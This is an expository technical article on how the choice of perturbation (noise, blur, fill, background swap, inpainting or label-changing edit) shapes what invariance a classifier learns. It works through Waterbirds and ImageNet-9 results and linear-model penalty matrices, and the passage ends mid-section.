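# How the choice of counterfactual perturbation defines what a trained invariance protects against

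## Teaching a model to ignore part of its input

A machine learning model is invariant to a change in its input when its output stays the same after the change. Engineers often want this property. For example, a program that sorts photographs of birds should give the same answer whether the bird stands on a beach or in a wood. A common method is to change only the part of each training example that should not matter, then train the model to give the same answer to the original and edited versions. The edit can be crude, such as random noise over the whole picture, or precise, such as a new background behind an untouched bird, and these two edits teach the model to ignore different things.

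### Why models pick up spurious cues

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. Training adjusts its parameters until its answers match the labels on a large set of examples, and the model can use any feature that helps it match them. If the task is to separate waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds, a model can score well by detecting water, which appears in most photographs of gulls, and never use the shape of the bill. Water is then a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but should not affect the answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a cow on a beach, which networks misclassify because cows in photographs usually stand on grass.

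Why the water and not the bird? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. On their account a learner settles on the model $p$ with the lowest total cost

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits it takes to describe the model, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits each label costs because the model predicts it imperfectly. "Water means waterbird" is short to describe and sometimes wrong. A model of bird anatomy is long to describe and wrong less often. It becomes the cheaper of the two only once $N$ exceeds the extra description length divided by the saving per label. In tests on handwritten digits with a misleading ink colour, networks changed features roughly where this sum predicts.

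More data does not necessarily solve the problem. If every waterbird in the training set stood on water, the anatomical model would save nothing per label, so no value of $N$ would favor it. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) varied the size of a training set sixteenfold and saw almost no change in how much their classifiers depended on backgrounds. Marty and colleagues also predict problems with very large training sets, because a learner with enough data can use complicated cues that reveal which source an image came from.

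The order in which a network learns features also matters. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a small two-layer network trained on data where the true label depends on whether two inputs differ, while a third input agrees with the label most of the time. They proved that the network learns the third input first, exponentially fast, and that the growth of this shortcut then suppresses the real signal. Accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the third input agrees with the label and to zero where it disagrees. The proof requires the examples where it disagrees to become vanishingly rare as the dimension of the data grows. When their share stays constant, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule as well, but keeps the shortcut.

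Modern classifiers still behave this way. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 models on images of objects pasted onto backgrounds that were more or less related to them. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most related. When six of the models were shown backgrounds with the object removed, they still picked the missing object from a thousand classes 13.3% of the time on average.

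### Counterfactuals, masks and labels

The ideal training pair for the gull would be two photographs of the same bird at the same instant, one with water behind it and one with land. The second photograph is a counterfactual, which is the input as it would have been if one factor had been different and everything else the same. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) note in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that nobody observes such inputs, and they turn the idea into a formal condition on models. A trainer instead has to use an edit, or perturbation, which only approximates the counterfactual. For example, a gull cut out and pasted into a bamboo forest may still have a ragged outline and lighting from the open sea.

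Many image edits start from a mask, a marking of which pixels belong to the region in question. Let $m$ be a grid with 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere. Replacing the background then gives

$$\tilde{x} = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot \hat{x},$$

where $x$ is the original image, $\hat{x}$ is the new content and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The gull survives, so "waterbird" is still correct. This is a label-preserving edit, and it teaches the model to ignore what changed. Exchange $m$ and $1-m$ and the formula deletes the gull and keeps the sea. Now "waterbird" is wrong, which makes the edit label-changing, and it teaches the model to respond to what changed. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, trained on both kinds. An empty sea has no correct class in a bird task, so for the label-changing images they penalised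 only the probability that the model still gave to the old label, with the loss $-\log(1-P(\text{old label}))$.

Whether an edit preserves the label depends on the task. Replacing a sea background with forest in a photo doesn't change the label "waterbird", but it does change the answer to "where was this taken?"

A claim of invariance also needs to specify which changes it covers. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) defines a model as invariant if its output is constant across a set of transformed versions of each image. In the paper's experiments, the set contained rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. A model that meets this definition can still fail on an image turned upside down, because the set doesn't include that rotation.

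### Three ways to train on an edit

In what follows, $f$ is the model, $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how wrong an answer is, $y$ is the correct label, and $T$ is the set of edits. Each edit $t$ in $T$ turns an input $x$ into an edited copy $t(x)$. All three methods below assume that the edits don't change the correct label.

Data augmentation trains on edited copies, each with its correct label:

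$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, \mathbb{E}_{t \in T}\; \ell(f(t(x)), y).$$

The set $T$ normally includes leaving the image unchanged. Augmentation trains the model to classify every copy correctly, but it doesn't directly compare the model's outputs across copies. If a model is 99% sure of the gull at sea and 70% sure of the gull in the forest, it classifies both correctly, and further training only pushes it to raise the 70%.

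A consistency loss makes the comparison directly. It adds a term that penalises differences between the outputs on an input and its edited copy:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, \mathbb{E}_{t \in T}\big[\, \ell(f(x), y) + \lambda \,\lVert f(x) - f(t(x)) \rVert^2 \,\big].$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the agreement term. This term needs no labels, but a model that gives every image the same output satisfies it fully, so the ordinary loss is still needed. For a linear model, the penalty matrix (the average outer product of the changes an edit makes to the input) shows exactly which directions of dependence the term discourages.

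Training on the worst edit looks for the copy on which the model does most badly and learns from that one:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, \max_{t \in T}\; \ell(f(t(x)), y).$$

For the gull, this means trying many backgrounds and keeping the most misleading one. Yang and colleagues proved that if the family of models is rich enough to contain every invariant function, any minimiser of this loss is invariant over the set. They also proved that this invariance doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy, provided the label is equally likely across all versions of an image. Real training only approximates these minimisers, and searching for the worst edit takes a lot of computation. In their experiments, a consistency loss on randomly drawn edits matched worst-edit training with a fraction of the computation.

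A model can classify edited images accurately without being invariant to the edits. *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) measured accuracy and invariance separately. Its invariance score measures whether the edited copies of one image lie closest to each other in the model's output, among all edited images of the same class. On handwritten digits with altered contrast, plain augmentation reached 95.4% accuracy under the worst alteration but an invariance score of only 37.5 out of 100. A squared-difference consistency loss raised accuracy to 97.4% and the invariance score to 41.3. The gain is modest, probably in part because training used only the original images and their negatives, while the test included four further contrast settings.

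### The kinds of edit

Adding random noise to the pixels of a photograph of a gull over the sea makes the bird and water grainy but leaves both recognisable. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which removes the ripples and feather detail but keeps the broad expanse of blue. Covering fills a masked region with something uninformative, such as flat grey, and can leave the gull on a blank background.

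Inpainting fills the masked region with generated content that fits its surroundings, so a masked gull is replaced with plausible open water. But the generator has its own learned correlations. Xiao and colleagues avoided learned inpainting because a generator might fill a gap in a flower with an insect, restoring the class they had removed. Resampling takes the replacement from other examples, so the gull may be placed against a forest from a photograph of a woodpecker, or just against a different stretch of sea.

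Object and attribute edits change one thing in a scene and leave the rest as it was, for example by deleting a fishing boat behind the gull. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, make such edits to images of cars in which a second object happens to predict the label. For text, Veitch and colleagues suggest changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review and checking that the model's prediction stays the same.

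### The test sets

The bird example comes from Waterbirds, a benchmark introduced by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto scenes from another. The water scenes show an ocean or lake, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) lists the resulting counts.

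| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1057 |

The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water. That makes it possible to measure worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious cue where the model does worst:

$$\min_{g} \; \text{Acc}_g,$$

with $g$ running over the four cells of the table. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary network that classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On test images it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

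Comparing such figures between papers takes some care, because Sagawa and colleagues weight their average by the training proportions, so the two common combinations dominate it, whereas Roder and Schweighofer average over the test images without reweighting. Roder and Schweighofer measured 74.9% accuracy on the worst group after ordinary training, and 33.4% after they removed the 240 mismatched images from the training set. They also tested Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, with an instruction to ignore the background, and it scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% on its worst group. Background reliance may not explain that whole gap. *SpurLens* (2025), which reports similar gaps for other models of this type, warns that the pasted look of the images could itself cause errors.

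ImageNet-9 deals with that problem by design. Xiao and colleagues took photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes, and grouped them into nine broad ones such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, with 450 test images each. Four versions of the test set matter here:

- Original: the photographs as they were.
- Mixed-Same: each object on a background from another image of its own class.
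- Mixed-Rand: each object on a background from a randomly chosen class.
- Mixed-Next: each object on a background from the next class in a fixed order, so that the background always points to the same wrong answer.

Mixed-Same serves as the control because its images have the same rough edges and leftover traces of the old background as those in Mixed-Rand. The difference in accuracy between the two therefore isolates the effect of the background's class. A ResNet-50, a widely used image network, trained on an enlarged version of the dataset scored 96.3% on Original, 89.9% on Mixed-Same and 75.6% on Mixed-Rand. The background's class thus accounts for about 14 of the roughly 21 points lost between Original and Mixed-Rand.

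*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital damage such as heavy compression. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes. Because these corruptions affect both the object and its background, a good score is little evidence of whether a model relies on backgrounds. Hendrycks and Dietterich intended the images only for testing and discouraged training on them, because the aim is to measure how a model handles corruptions it has not seen before.

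An older finding that they cite complicates that aim. A network tuned on one type of blur does not necessarily learn to handle the others. If invariance can fail to carry over between types of blur, it may also fail to carry over from noise to backgrounds, or from pasted forests to real ones. Training exposes the model only to the differences that the edit makes, which leaves open which other differences it will ignore.

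## What each edit penalises, in a linear model

A linear model multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the weights show exactly how much the output depends on each part of the image. The effect of an edit follows from a few lines of algebra.

### From an edit to its penalty matrix

Let $f(x) = w \cdot x$, where $x$ lists the pixel values and $w$ the weights. An edit adds a vector $d$ to the image. Outside the mask $d$ is zero, and inside the mask it is the new content minus the old. Since the model is linear, its output changes by $w \cdot d$, whatever else the image contains. The consistency loss is the average square of that change:

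$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+d)-f(x))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot d)^2\big] = w^\top M w, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[dd^\top].$$

The diagonal entries of the penalty matrix $M$ give the average squared change in each pixel. The off-diagonal entries show whether two pixels tend to change together. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus $\lambda\, w^\top M w$.

An average of squares is zero only if every square is zero. So if $w^\top M w = 0$, the edit never changes the output, and the weights $w$ incur no penalty at any $\lambda$. This holds even if the weights lower the ordinary loss by relying on a spurious cue. Pixels outside the mask are the simplest case, because their rows and columns in $M$ contain only zeros.

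### The matrix for each edit

Let $u$ be the original content of the masked region, with mean $\mu$, covariance $\Sigma$ and second moment $S = \mathbb{E}[uu^\top] = \Sigma + \mu\mu^\top$. The matrices below cover only this region.

**Noise.** Independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on each pixel gives $M = \sigma^2 I$. This penalises every direction equally, including directions in which real backgrounds never differ. Random blanking is a similar edit that sets each pixel to zero with probability $q$ and scales up the rest to keep the average unchanged. Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022) derived its matrix in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*. In this notation, it is $\frac{q}{1-q}\,\mathrm{diag}(S)$, which penalises pixels with large values more but does not account for how the pixels vary together.

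**Blur.** If the matrix $B$ averages neighbouring pixels, then $d = Bu - u$ and $M = (I-B)\,S\,(I-B)^\top$. The penalty is zero for a model that uses only the region's average brightness, provided the blur preserves that average, and positive for a model that uses fine stripes.

Filling the region with the average background gives $d = \mu - u$ and $M = \Sigma$. Any other constant fill $c$, such as flat black, adds $(\mu - c)(\mu - c)^\top$ to $M$, which also penalises the model for depending on the difference between that fill and the average background.

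**Swapping.** Suppose the new content comes from another example chosen at random. The old and new regions are then independent draws from the same distribution, so each contributes $\Sigma$ and $M = 2\Sigma$. Random swapping and mean filling therefore penalise the same directions, and someone training with a consistency loss could replace one with the other by changing $\lambda$.

Swapping only between examples of the same class gives $M = 2\Sigma_W$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the average covariance within a class. The total covariance $\Sigma$ is the sum of $\Sigma_W$ and the covariance between class averages. Same-class swaps leave out the between-class covariance, which is what makes a background predictive in a linear model. They still penalise a cue to the extent that it varies within a class. In the Waterbirds training set, for example, a same-class swap occasionally exchanges water for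 land. Calculated from the training counts, the penalty on a land-or-water cue is about a quarter of the penalty from a random swap.

A perfect inpainter draws its fill from the true distribution of the region $u$ given the surroundings $v$. Given $v$, the original and the fill are then independent draws from the same distribution, so $M = 2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(u \mid v)]$. Anything the surroundings fully determine is the same in both, so it is not penalised. Real inpainters depart from this ideal.

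**Adding or removing an object** with a fixed appearance $a$ gives $d = \pm a$ and $M = aa^\top$. This matrix has rank one, so it penalises only the direction $a$. The model has to keep the object's total weight $w \cdot a$ near zero, but it can still use everything else in the region.

### A two-pixel example

Suppose the masked region has two pixels, and the label $y$ is $+1$ for waterbirds and $-1$ for landbirds, with both classes equally common. The cue is a tint, $u = (y, y)$, so both pixels are bright behind a waterbird and dark behind a landbird. The same tint is visible outside the mask. A model with weights $w = (0.5, 0.5)$ on the two pixels recovers $y$ exactly.

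Unit-variance noise gives this model a penalty (the average squared change in its output) of $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. A blur that replaces both pixels with their average leaves $(y, y)$ unchanged, so the penalty is 0. Filling with the mean, which is zero here, moves the output from $y$ to 0, so the penalty is 1. An ideal inpainter reproduces the tint from the surroundings, and a same-class swap brings in an identical tint, so both penalties are 0. A random swap brings in the same tint half the time and the opposite tint otherwise. The opposite tint moves the output by 2, so the penalty is $\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 4 = 2$.

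If a stripe, $u = (y, -y)$, replaces the tint, the model picks it up with $w = (0.5, -0.5)$. Averaging the two pixels removes the stripe, so the blur penalty is now 1.

| Edit | Penalty matrix | Cost of using the tint | Cost of using the stripe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, $\sigma^2 = 1$ | $\sigma^2 I$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Averaging blur | $(I-B)S(I-B)^\top$ | 0 | 1 |
| Mean fill | $\Sigma$ | 1 | 1 |
| Swap with any example | $2\Sigma$ | 2 | 2 |
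| Swap within the class | $2\Sigma_W$ | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal inpainting | $2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(u \mid v)]$ | 0 | 0 |
| Adding or removing a tint, $a = (1,1)$ | $aa^\top$ | 1 | 0 |

### What the trained model does

How much a given cost changes the model depends on what else the model could use. Add a feature of the bird itself, $b = y + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with unit variance. The bird is informative but imperfect, while the tint matches the label in every training image. Let the model be $f = \alpha b + \beta r$, where $r$ is the tint as read from the two masked pixels, and suppose for now that it has no access to the tint anywhere else. With $k$ for the cost in the table, training minimises

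$$(1 - \alpha - \beta)^2 + \alpha^2 + \lambda k \beta^2,$$

and the solution is

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + 2\lambda k}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda k}{1 + 2\lambda k}.$$

The last column below is the accuracy on test images where the tint points to the wrong class, with $\lambda = 1$.

| Edit | $k$ | Weight on tint, $\beta$ | Weight on bird, $\alpha$ | Accuracy when the tint is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
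| Blur, same-class swap or ideal inpainting | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Noise | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 16% |
| Mean fill | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% |
| Random swap | 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 69% |

As $\lambda$ grows, the last three rows all approach $\beta = 0$ and an accuracy of 84%, the best achievable from the bird alone. The first row stays at 0% for every $\lambda$. A trainer can therefore compensate for a small penalty by increasing $\lambda$, but this doesn't help if the edit leaves the cue unchanged.

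Even the random swap depends on the assumption that the model reads the tint only inside the mask. If the model can also use the copy outside, the swap fails, because the model moves its weight to the unmasked pixels, where the penalty is zero, and still ignores the bird.

### Choosing edits that cover the cue

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, proved how much protection this kind of penalty can give when its matrix covers the right directions. They used several images of the same object instead of artificial edits, and penalised the variance of the model's output among images with the same label and identity. The expected squared difference between the outputs for two random images in such a group is twice that variance, so the method amounts to a consistency loss whose $M$ comes from natural differences between the images.

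Their theorem concerns logistic regression, a linear model that converts its weighted sum into a probability. They divide the features of an image into core features and style features, such as lighting, whose distribution may shift after training. If style acts linearly on the image, then with unlimited data and an infinitely strong penalty, the model reaches the lowest possible worst-case loss over arbitrarily large shifts in style, while ordinary training has an infinite worst-case loss. The proof assumes that style varies in every direction within a group and that there are at least as many grouped observations as style dimensions. In a two-dimensional simulation with 20,000 points, 500 of them grouped, ordinary training misclassified about 51% of the shifted test points and the penalised model almost none.

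In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) studied a linear model in which a hidden common cause affects both input and label, creating a misleading correlation between them. They proved that, with unlimited data, adding random label-preserving shifts never worsens the resulting bias, and reduces it only if the shifts move the input along the spurious features. The result supports generous use of such edits, but choosing edits that change those features still takes knowledge of the task.

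Covering too much also has a price. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, analysed a linear version of recognising animals in photographs from fixed wildlife cameras. Some background features indicate habitat, which helps to predict the species at any camera. Others, such as the exact number of trees, identify one camera and predict species only by coincidence among the few cameras in the training set. The authors compared three kinds of augmentation by their excess error on new cameras, meaning the error beyond that of the best linear model:

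- Edits that change neither kind of background feature, such as mirroring the image, give the same model as no edits at all, if data per camera is unlimited.
- Edits that randomise the whole background have an excess error that stays constant however many cameras the training set includes, because the model loses the habitat information.
- Edits that randomise only the coincidental details have an excess error that shrinks roughly as $\log D / D$, where $D$ is the number of cameras.

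For the first kind, the excess error is at least $1 - D/p$ times the excess error from randomising everything, where $p$ is the number of background dimensions. With $D = 50$ cameras and $p = 505$, the mirrored images therefore leave at least 90% of the excess error of a model that discards the background completely. Pasting real animals only onto backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the same species also beat pasting them onto any background, though the gap there was small.

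### Augmentation and edits that shift the average

In a linear model with squared error, the effect of data augmentation is easy to compare with that of a consistency loss. Let $s(x) = \mathbb{E}[d \mid x]$ be the average change that the edit makes to the image $x$. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x+d) - y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot x - y)^2\big] + w^\top M w + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot x - y)(w\cdot s(x))\big].$$

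The first two terms are the ordinary loss and the consistency loss with $\lambda = 1$. If the edit leaves the average input unchanged, as noise does, then $s(x) = 0$, the last term vanishes and the two methods are the same. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) notes that linear regression on noisy inputs is exactly ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights.

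Fills, swaps and blurs usually do shift the average input. Lin and colleagues write the augmented loss in a form that makes the consequence clear:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x+s(x)) - y)^2\big] + w^\top C\, w,$$

where $C$ is the covariance of the edited copies around their own average. The model fits the labels to the average edited image, and it pays a penalty only for the spread. A consistency loss penalises the shift as well, since $M = C + \mathbb{E}[s(x)s(x)^\top]$.

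With mean filling, the filled image is always the same and $C$ is zero. Suppose half of the training images in the two-pixel example are originals and half have the tint filled in. Minimising the augmented loss gives $\beta = 2/3$ and $\alpha = 1/3$. The tint reading is zero on the filled copies, so $\beta$ has no effect there, while on the originals the tint is as useful as it was before augmentation. The model gets only 16% accuracy on images with the wrong tint, and longer training doesn't help.

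Replacing the fills with random swaps in the same half-and-half mixture gives $\beta = 2/7$ and $\alpha = 3/7$, and raises accuracy on wrong-tint images to 63%. If every training image has a swapped background, $\beta$ falls to zero. Fills and random swaps have the same effect in a consistency loss, apart from the factor of two, but very different effects as augmentation, because a fill removes the tint whereas a swap pairs misleading tints with the correct label.

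Augmentation can also produce exact invariance when the edits form a complete set of symmetries, such as all rotations. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proves that ridge regression on infinitely many augmented copies of the data gives the same weights as ridge regression on only the part of the input that the symmetries leave unchanged.

For edits that shift the average, Lin and colleagues identify two extra sources of test error. The edited inputs are distributed differently from the test inputs, and the labels belong to the original images instead of the average edited ones. Both matter more when the model predicts a number than when it chooses a class. For example, training on inputs multiplied by two halves every weight. This halves the model's numerical predictions on unedited inputs but doesn't change their sign, so the choice between two classes stays the same.

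Even where both methods aim at the same invariance, they can use data with different efficiency. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, compared them in linear regression with $p$ input dimensions, $N$ examples and label noise of variance $\tau^2$. Let $r$ be the number of independent directions in which the edits change the inputs, which is the rank of $M$. If the edits preserve the label and the model must give identical outputs on each pair, the expected excess error is

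$$\frac{(p - r)\,\tau^2}{N}.$$

The constraint removes $r$ directions before the model learns from the labels. With augmentation, the model still has to learn from noisy labels that those directions don't matter, so the numerator of the error becomes $(p - r + r')\,\tau^2$, where $r'$ lies between 0 and $r$ depending on the edits. For 30 dimensions, 50 examples, unit noise and edits that touch 25 dimensions, the error is 0.1 with the constraint and between 0.1 and 0.6 with augmentation.

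The comparison changes if the edits alter something the label depends on. Forcing identical outputs would then remove a useful feature. With a suitable finite $\lambda$, the consistency method's excess error still goes to zero as the number of examples grows, because the method uses the labels only with the original inputs. Augmentation attaches those labels to edited inputs, for which they are slightly wrong, and this leaves an error that more data doesn't remove.

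The paper also reports an experiment with a deep network trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred classes, with seven edited copies of each image. Augmentation reached 69.4% test accuracy. The consistency loss reached 68.6% with $\lambda = 1$, 70.6% with $\lambda = 5$ and 68.7% with $\lambda = 20$, so its advantage depended on the choice of $\lambda$. It also depended on mild edits. With one random transformation per copy, the consistency loss reached 70.7% and augmentation 68.6%, but with ten in succession, the consistency loss reached 69.0% and augmentation 69.7%. The paper attributes this reversal to edits that had changed the correct answer.

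### Edits that change the label

A label-changing edit has almost the opposite effect on a linear model. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) studied training sets in which each example is paired with an edited copy that has the opposite label. In the bird example, the edit would turn the waterbird into a landbird and keep the tint. Each tint then appears equally often with both labels, so it no longer predicts the label, and the model stops using it even though the edits don't change it.

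The model may also learn to ignore everything else that the edits leave unchanged. Suppose the bill and the feet both identify a waterbird, and the edits change only the bill. The feet now appear equally often with both labels, just like the tint, so the model learns to ignore them too. Joshi and He proved that such incomplete edits can be worse than none. In their setting, where all features have unit variance and the robust and spurious features are equally informative, this happens when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the robust signal, measured by the squared distance of the class averages from zero.

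### Where the linear picture stops

For logistic regression, Wager and colleagues show that the noise penalty is approximately the linear-model penalty with each example weighted by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one class. The weight is 0.25 for a prediction of 50% and about 0.01 for a prediction of 99%, so the penalty on confident predictions is small.

Random blanking places only a small penalty on relying on a feature that is usually absent but decisive when present. In a simulation with 50 such features, each active in 4% of examples, and 1,000 uninformative ones, training with blanking gave 73% accuracy on examples where a useful feature was active, compared with 66% for a ridge penalty. The rare features in this simulation were genuine, but blanking would also place only a small penalty on relying on a watermark that appears on a few photographs of one class.

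The approximation does not always match the exact blanking penalty, which, according to *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014), does not fade as predictions become more confident and stays bounded even when a single weight goes to infinity. Deep networks depart further from the linear case. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) finds that when training randomly blanks a network's internal units as well as its inputs, the penalty can be negative and depends on the labels. A matrix computed from the edits alone cannot capture either effect.

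Part of the linear result carries over to neural networks. If the earlier layers of a network are fixed, the final layer is a linear model of the features they produce, and the same algebra applies with $d$ as the change in those features. For small edits to the image itself, the output changes by roughly $\nabla f(x) \cdot d$, with the gradient in place of $w$. *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples* (Balestriero, Misra and LeCun, 2022) similarly finds that, for the training loss to stay stable from one random edit to the next, its gradient with respect to the image, and so its remaining dependence on the image, must point in the direction in which the edited copies vary least.

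In a nonlinear model, the gradient differs from image to image, and small edits constrain it only near the training examples. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on points in a plane, where only the horizontal position should matter, and penalised sensitivity to the vertical position at each training point. The boundary between the classes was nearly vertical at those points but curved between them, so the network still used the vertical position elsewhere.

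Larger edits cover a wider range of changes but can miss variation within that range. In a linear model, equal outputs for a bright and a dark tint imply the same output for every tint in between. A deep network can give equal outputs for those two tints and a different output for one in between, so training it to give the same output on sea and forest backgrounds doesn't guarantee that output on a marsh background.

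## Noise and blur

Noise and blur are easy to apply because neither needs new image content. In the linear model, noise penalised every direction of dependence equally, while blur penalised only dependence on the detail it removed. Deep networks behave in much the same way.

### Noise inside a mask

An engineer who knows where the spurious cue lies can add noise only there. Let $m$ be 1 on the pixels the model should ignore and 0 elsewhere, the reverse of the bird mask used earlier. Heo and colleagues kept the ordinary loss and added a second one, computed on copies of the images with noise where $m$ is 1. They compared three ways of choosing the noise.

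With random noise, training minimises

$$\ell(f(x),y) + \frac{\alpha}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\ell\big(f(x+m\odot\varepsilon_j),\,y\big), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

where $J$ is the number of noisy copies per image and $\alpha$ is the weight of the second loss.

Worst-case noise replaces the average with a maximum over all noise that changes no pixel by more than $\kappa$:

$$\ell(f(x),y) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x+m\odot\varepsilon),\,y\big).$$

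Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network. The usual search method, projected gradient descent, takes repeated steps in the direction that raises the loss and trims any pixel change larger than $\kappa$. It finds harmful noise, but not necessarily the most harmful noise.

Interval bounds, by contrast, overestimate the effect of noise. The method starts with the range $[x-\kappa m,\; x+\kappa m]$ for the pixels and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain every value each unit could take. At the output, it combines the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible score for every other class, and the second loss applies to these pessimistic scores. If the correct class still has the highest score, no noise within $\kappa$ can change the prediction. The ranges become looser with every layer, so Heo and colleagues recommend the method only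 for networks of fewer than about four layers.

### Small noise and the gradient

When the noise is small, the average squared change in the output is roughly

$$\sigma^2\,\lVert m\odot\nabla f(x)\rVert^2,$$

which is the linear model's noise penalty with the gradient in place of the weights. A consistency loss on small noise is therefore a penalty on the gradient inside the mask.

Data augmentation with squared error gives the same penalty plus one more term, $\sigma^2\,(f(x)-y)\,h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $f$ over the masked pixels. Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that this term is roughly zero at the optimum when data are plentiful. The best model's errors average to zero at each input, so their product with $h(x)$ does too. In 2017, Ross and colleagues penalised the masked gradient directly, without adding noise. Heo and colleagues use that work as their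 main comparison.

A gradient of zero at every training image is weaker protection than it sounds. Let the background tint $t$ again be $1$ behind waterbirds and $-1$ behind landbirds, and let the model be

$$f(t) = \frac{3t - t^3}{2}.$$

This model outputs exactly $1$ for waterbirds and $-1$ for landbirds, using only the tint. Its gradient is $\tfrac32(1-t^2)$, which is zero at both training values, so a gradient penalty has no effect on it. Random noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ penalizes it only slightly, since the average squared change in the output is 0.0007, compared with 0.01 for the straight line $f(t)=t$. With $\sigma = 1$, the average is 10.5, compared with 1 for the straight line. To penalize this model substantially, the noise must be large enough to reach the tints between the training values, where the output changes.

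Heo and colleagues proved two related results for a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits smooth functions to data. In their setting, the model takes two inputs and should ignore the second. Let $\rho$ be the expected value of $1/\theta^2$, where $\theta$ is the distance over which the function typically varies.

Their Theorem 1 covers a model whose gradient in the second input is zero at every training point. Moving that input by $\delta$ still changes the output by at least an amount proportional to $\delta\rho$. The proof assumes $\delta$ is small compared with the test point's distance from the training points. To make the change small, the trainer has to make $\rho$ small, which forces the function to vary slowly in every direction, including the one that carries the real signal.

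Theorem 2 covers training on perturbed inputs. Let $C$ be the largest gap, measured along the second input, between any possible input and the nearest one on which the trained model has a low loss. Then

$$\lvert f(x+[0,\delta]) - f(x)\rvert \;\le\; 2\,C\rho\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max},$$

where $\delta_{\max}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the largest displacement and the largest output. Noise that covers the whole range of the second input can shrink $C$, which limits the change without extra smoothing. The theorem does not guarantee that training will achieve a small $C$, and with many masked pixels it may not.

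A newer method closes the gap between training points by penalising the largest masked gradient in a neighbourhood of each image. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, minimise

$$\ell(f(x),y) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\xi\rVert<\epsilon}\big\lVert m\odot\nabla f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\rVert.$$

If the masked gradient never exceeds $\delta$ in the neighbourhood, moving the masked pixels a distance $r$ within it changes the output by at most $\delta r$. The cubic model above fails this test because its gradient reaches 1.5 at $t=0$. The maximum gradient again cannot be computed exactly, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by random sampling, gradient-based search or interval bounds.

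### A cue copied over many pixels

Independent noise has another weakness, which appears even in a linear model. Suppose the label is $y=\pm1$ and each of $D$ masked pixels equals $y$ exactly, as in a background of uniform colour. The bird provides one unmasked feature, equal to $y$ plus noise of variance $1/K$, so this feature is more reliable when $K$ is larger. Training adds independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each masked pixel.

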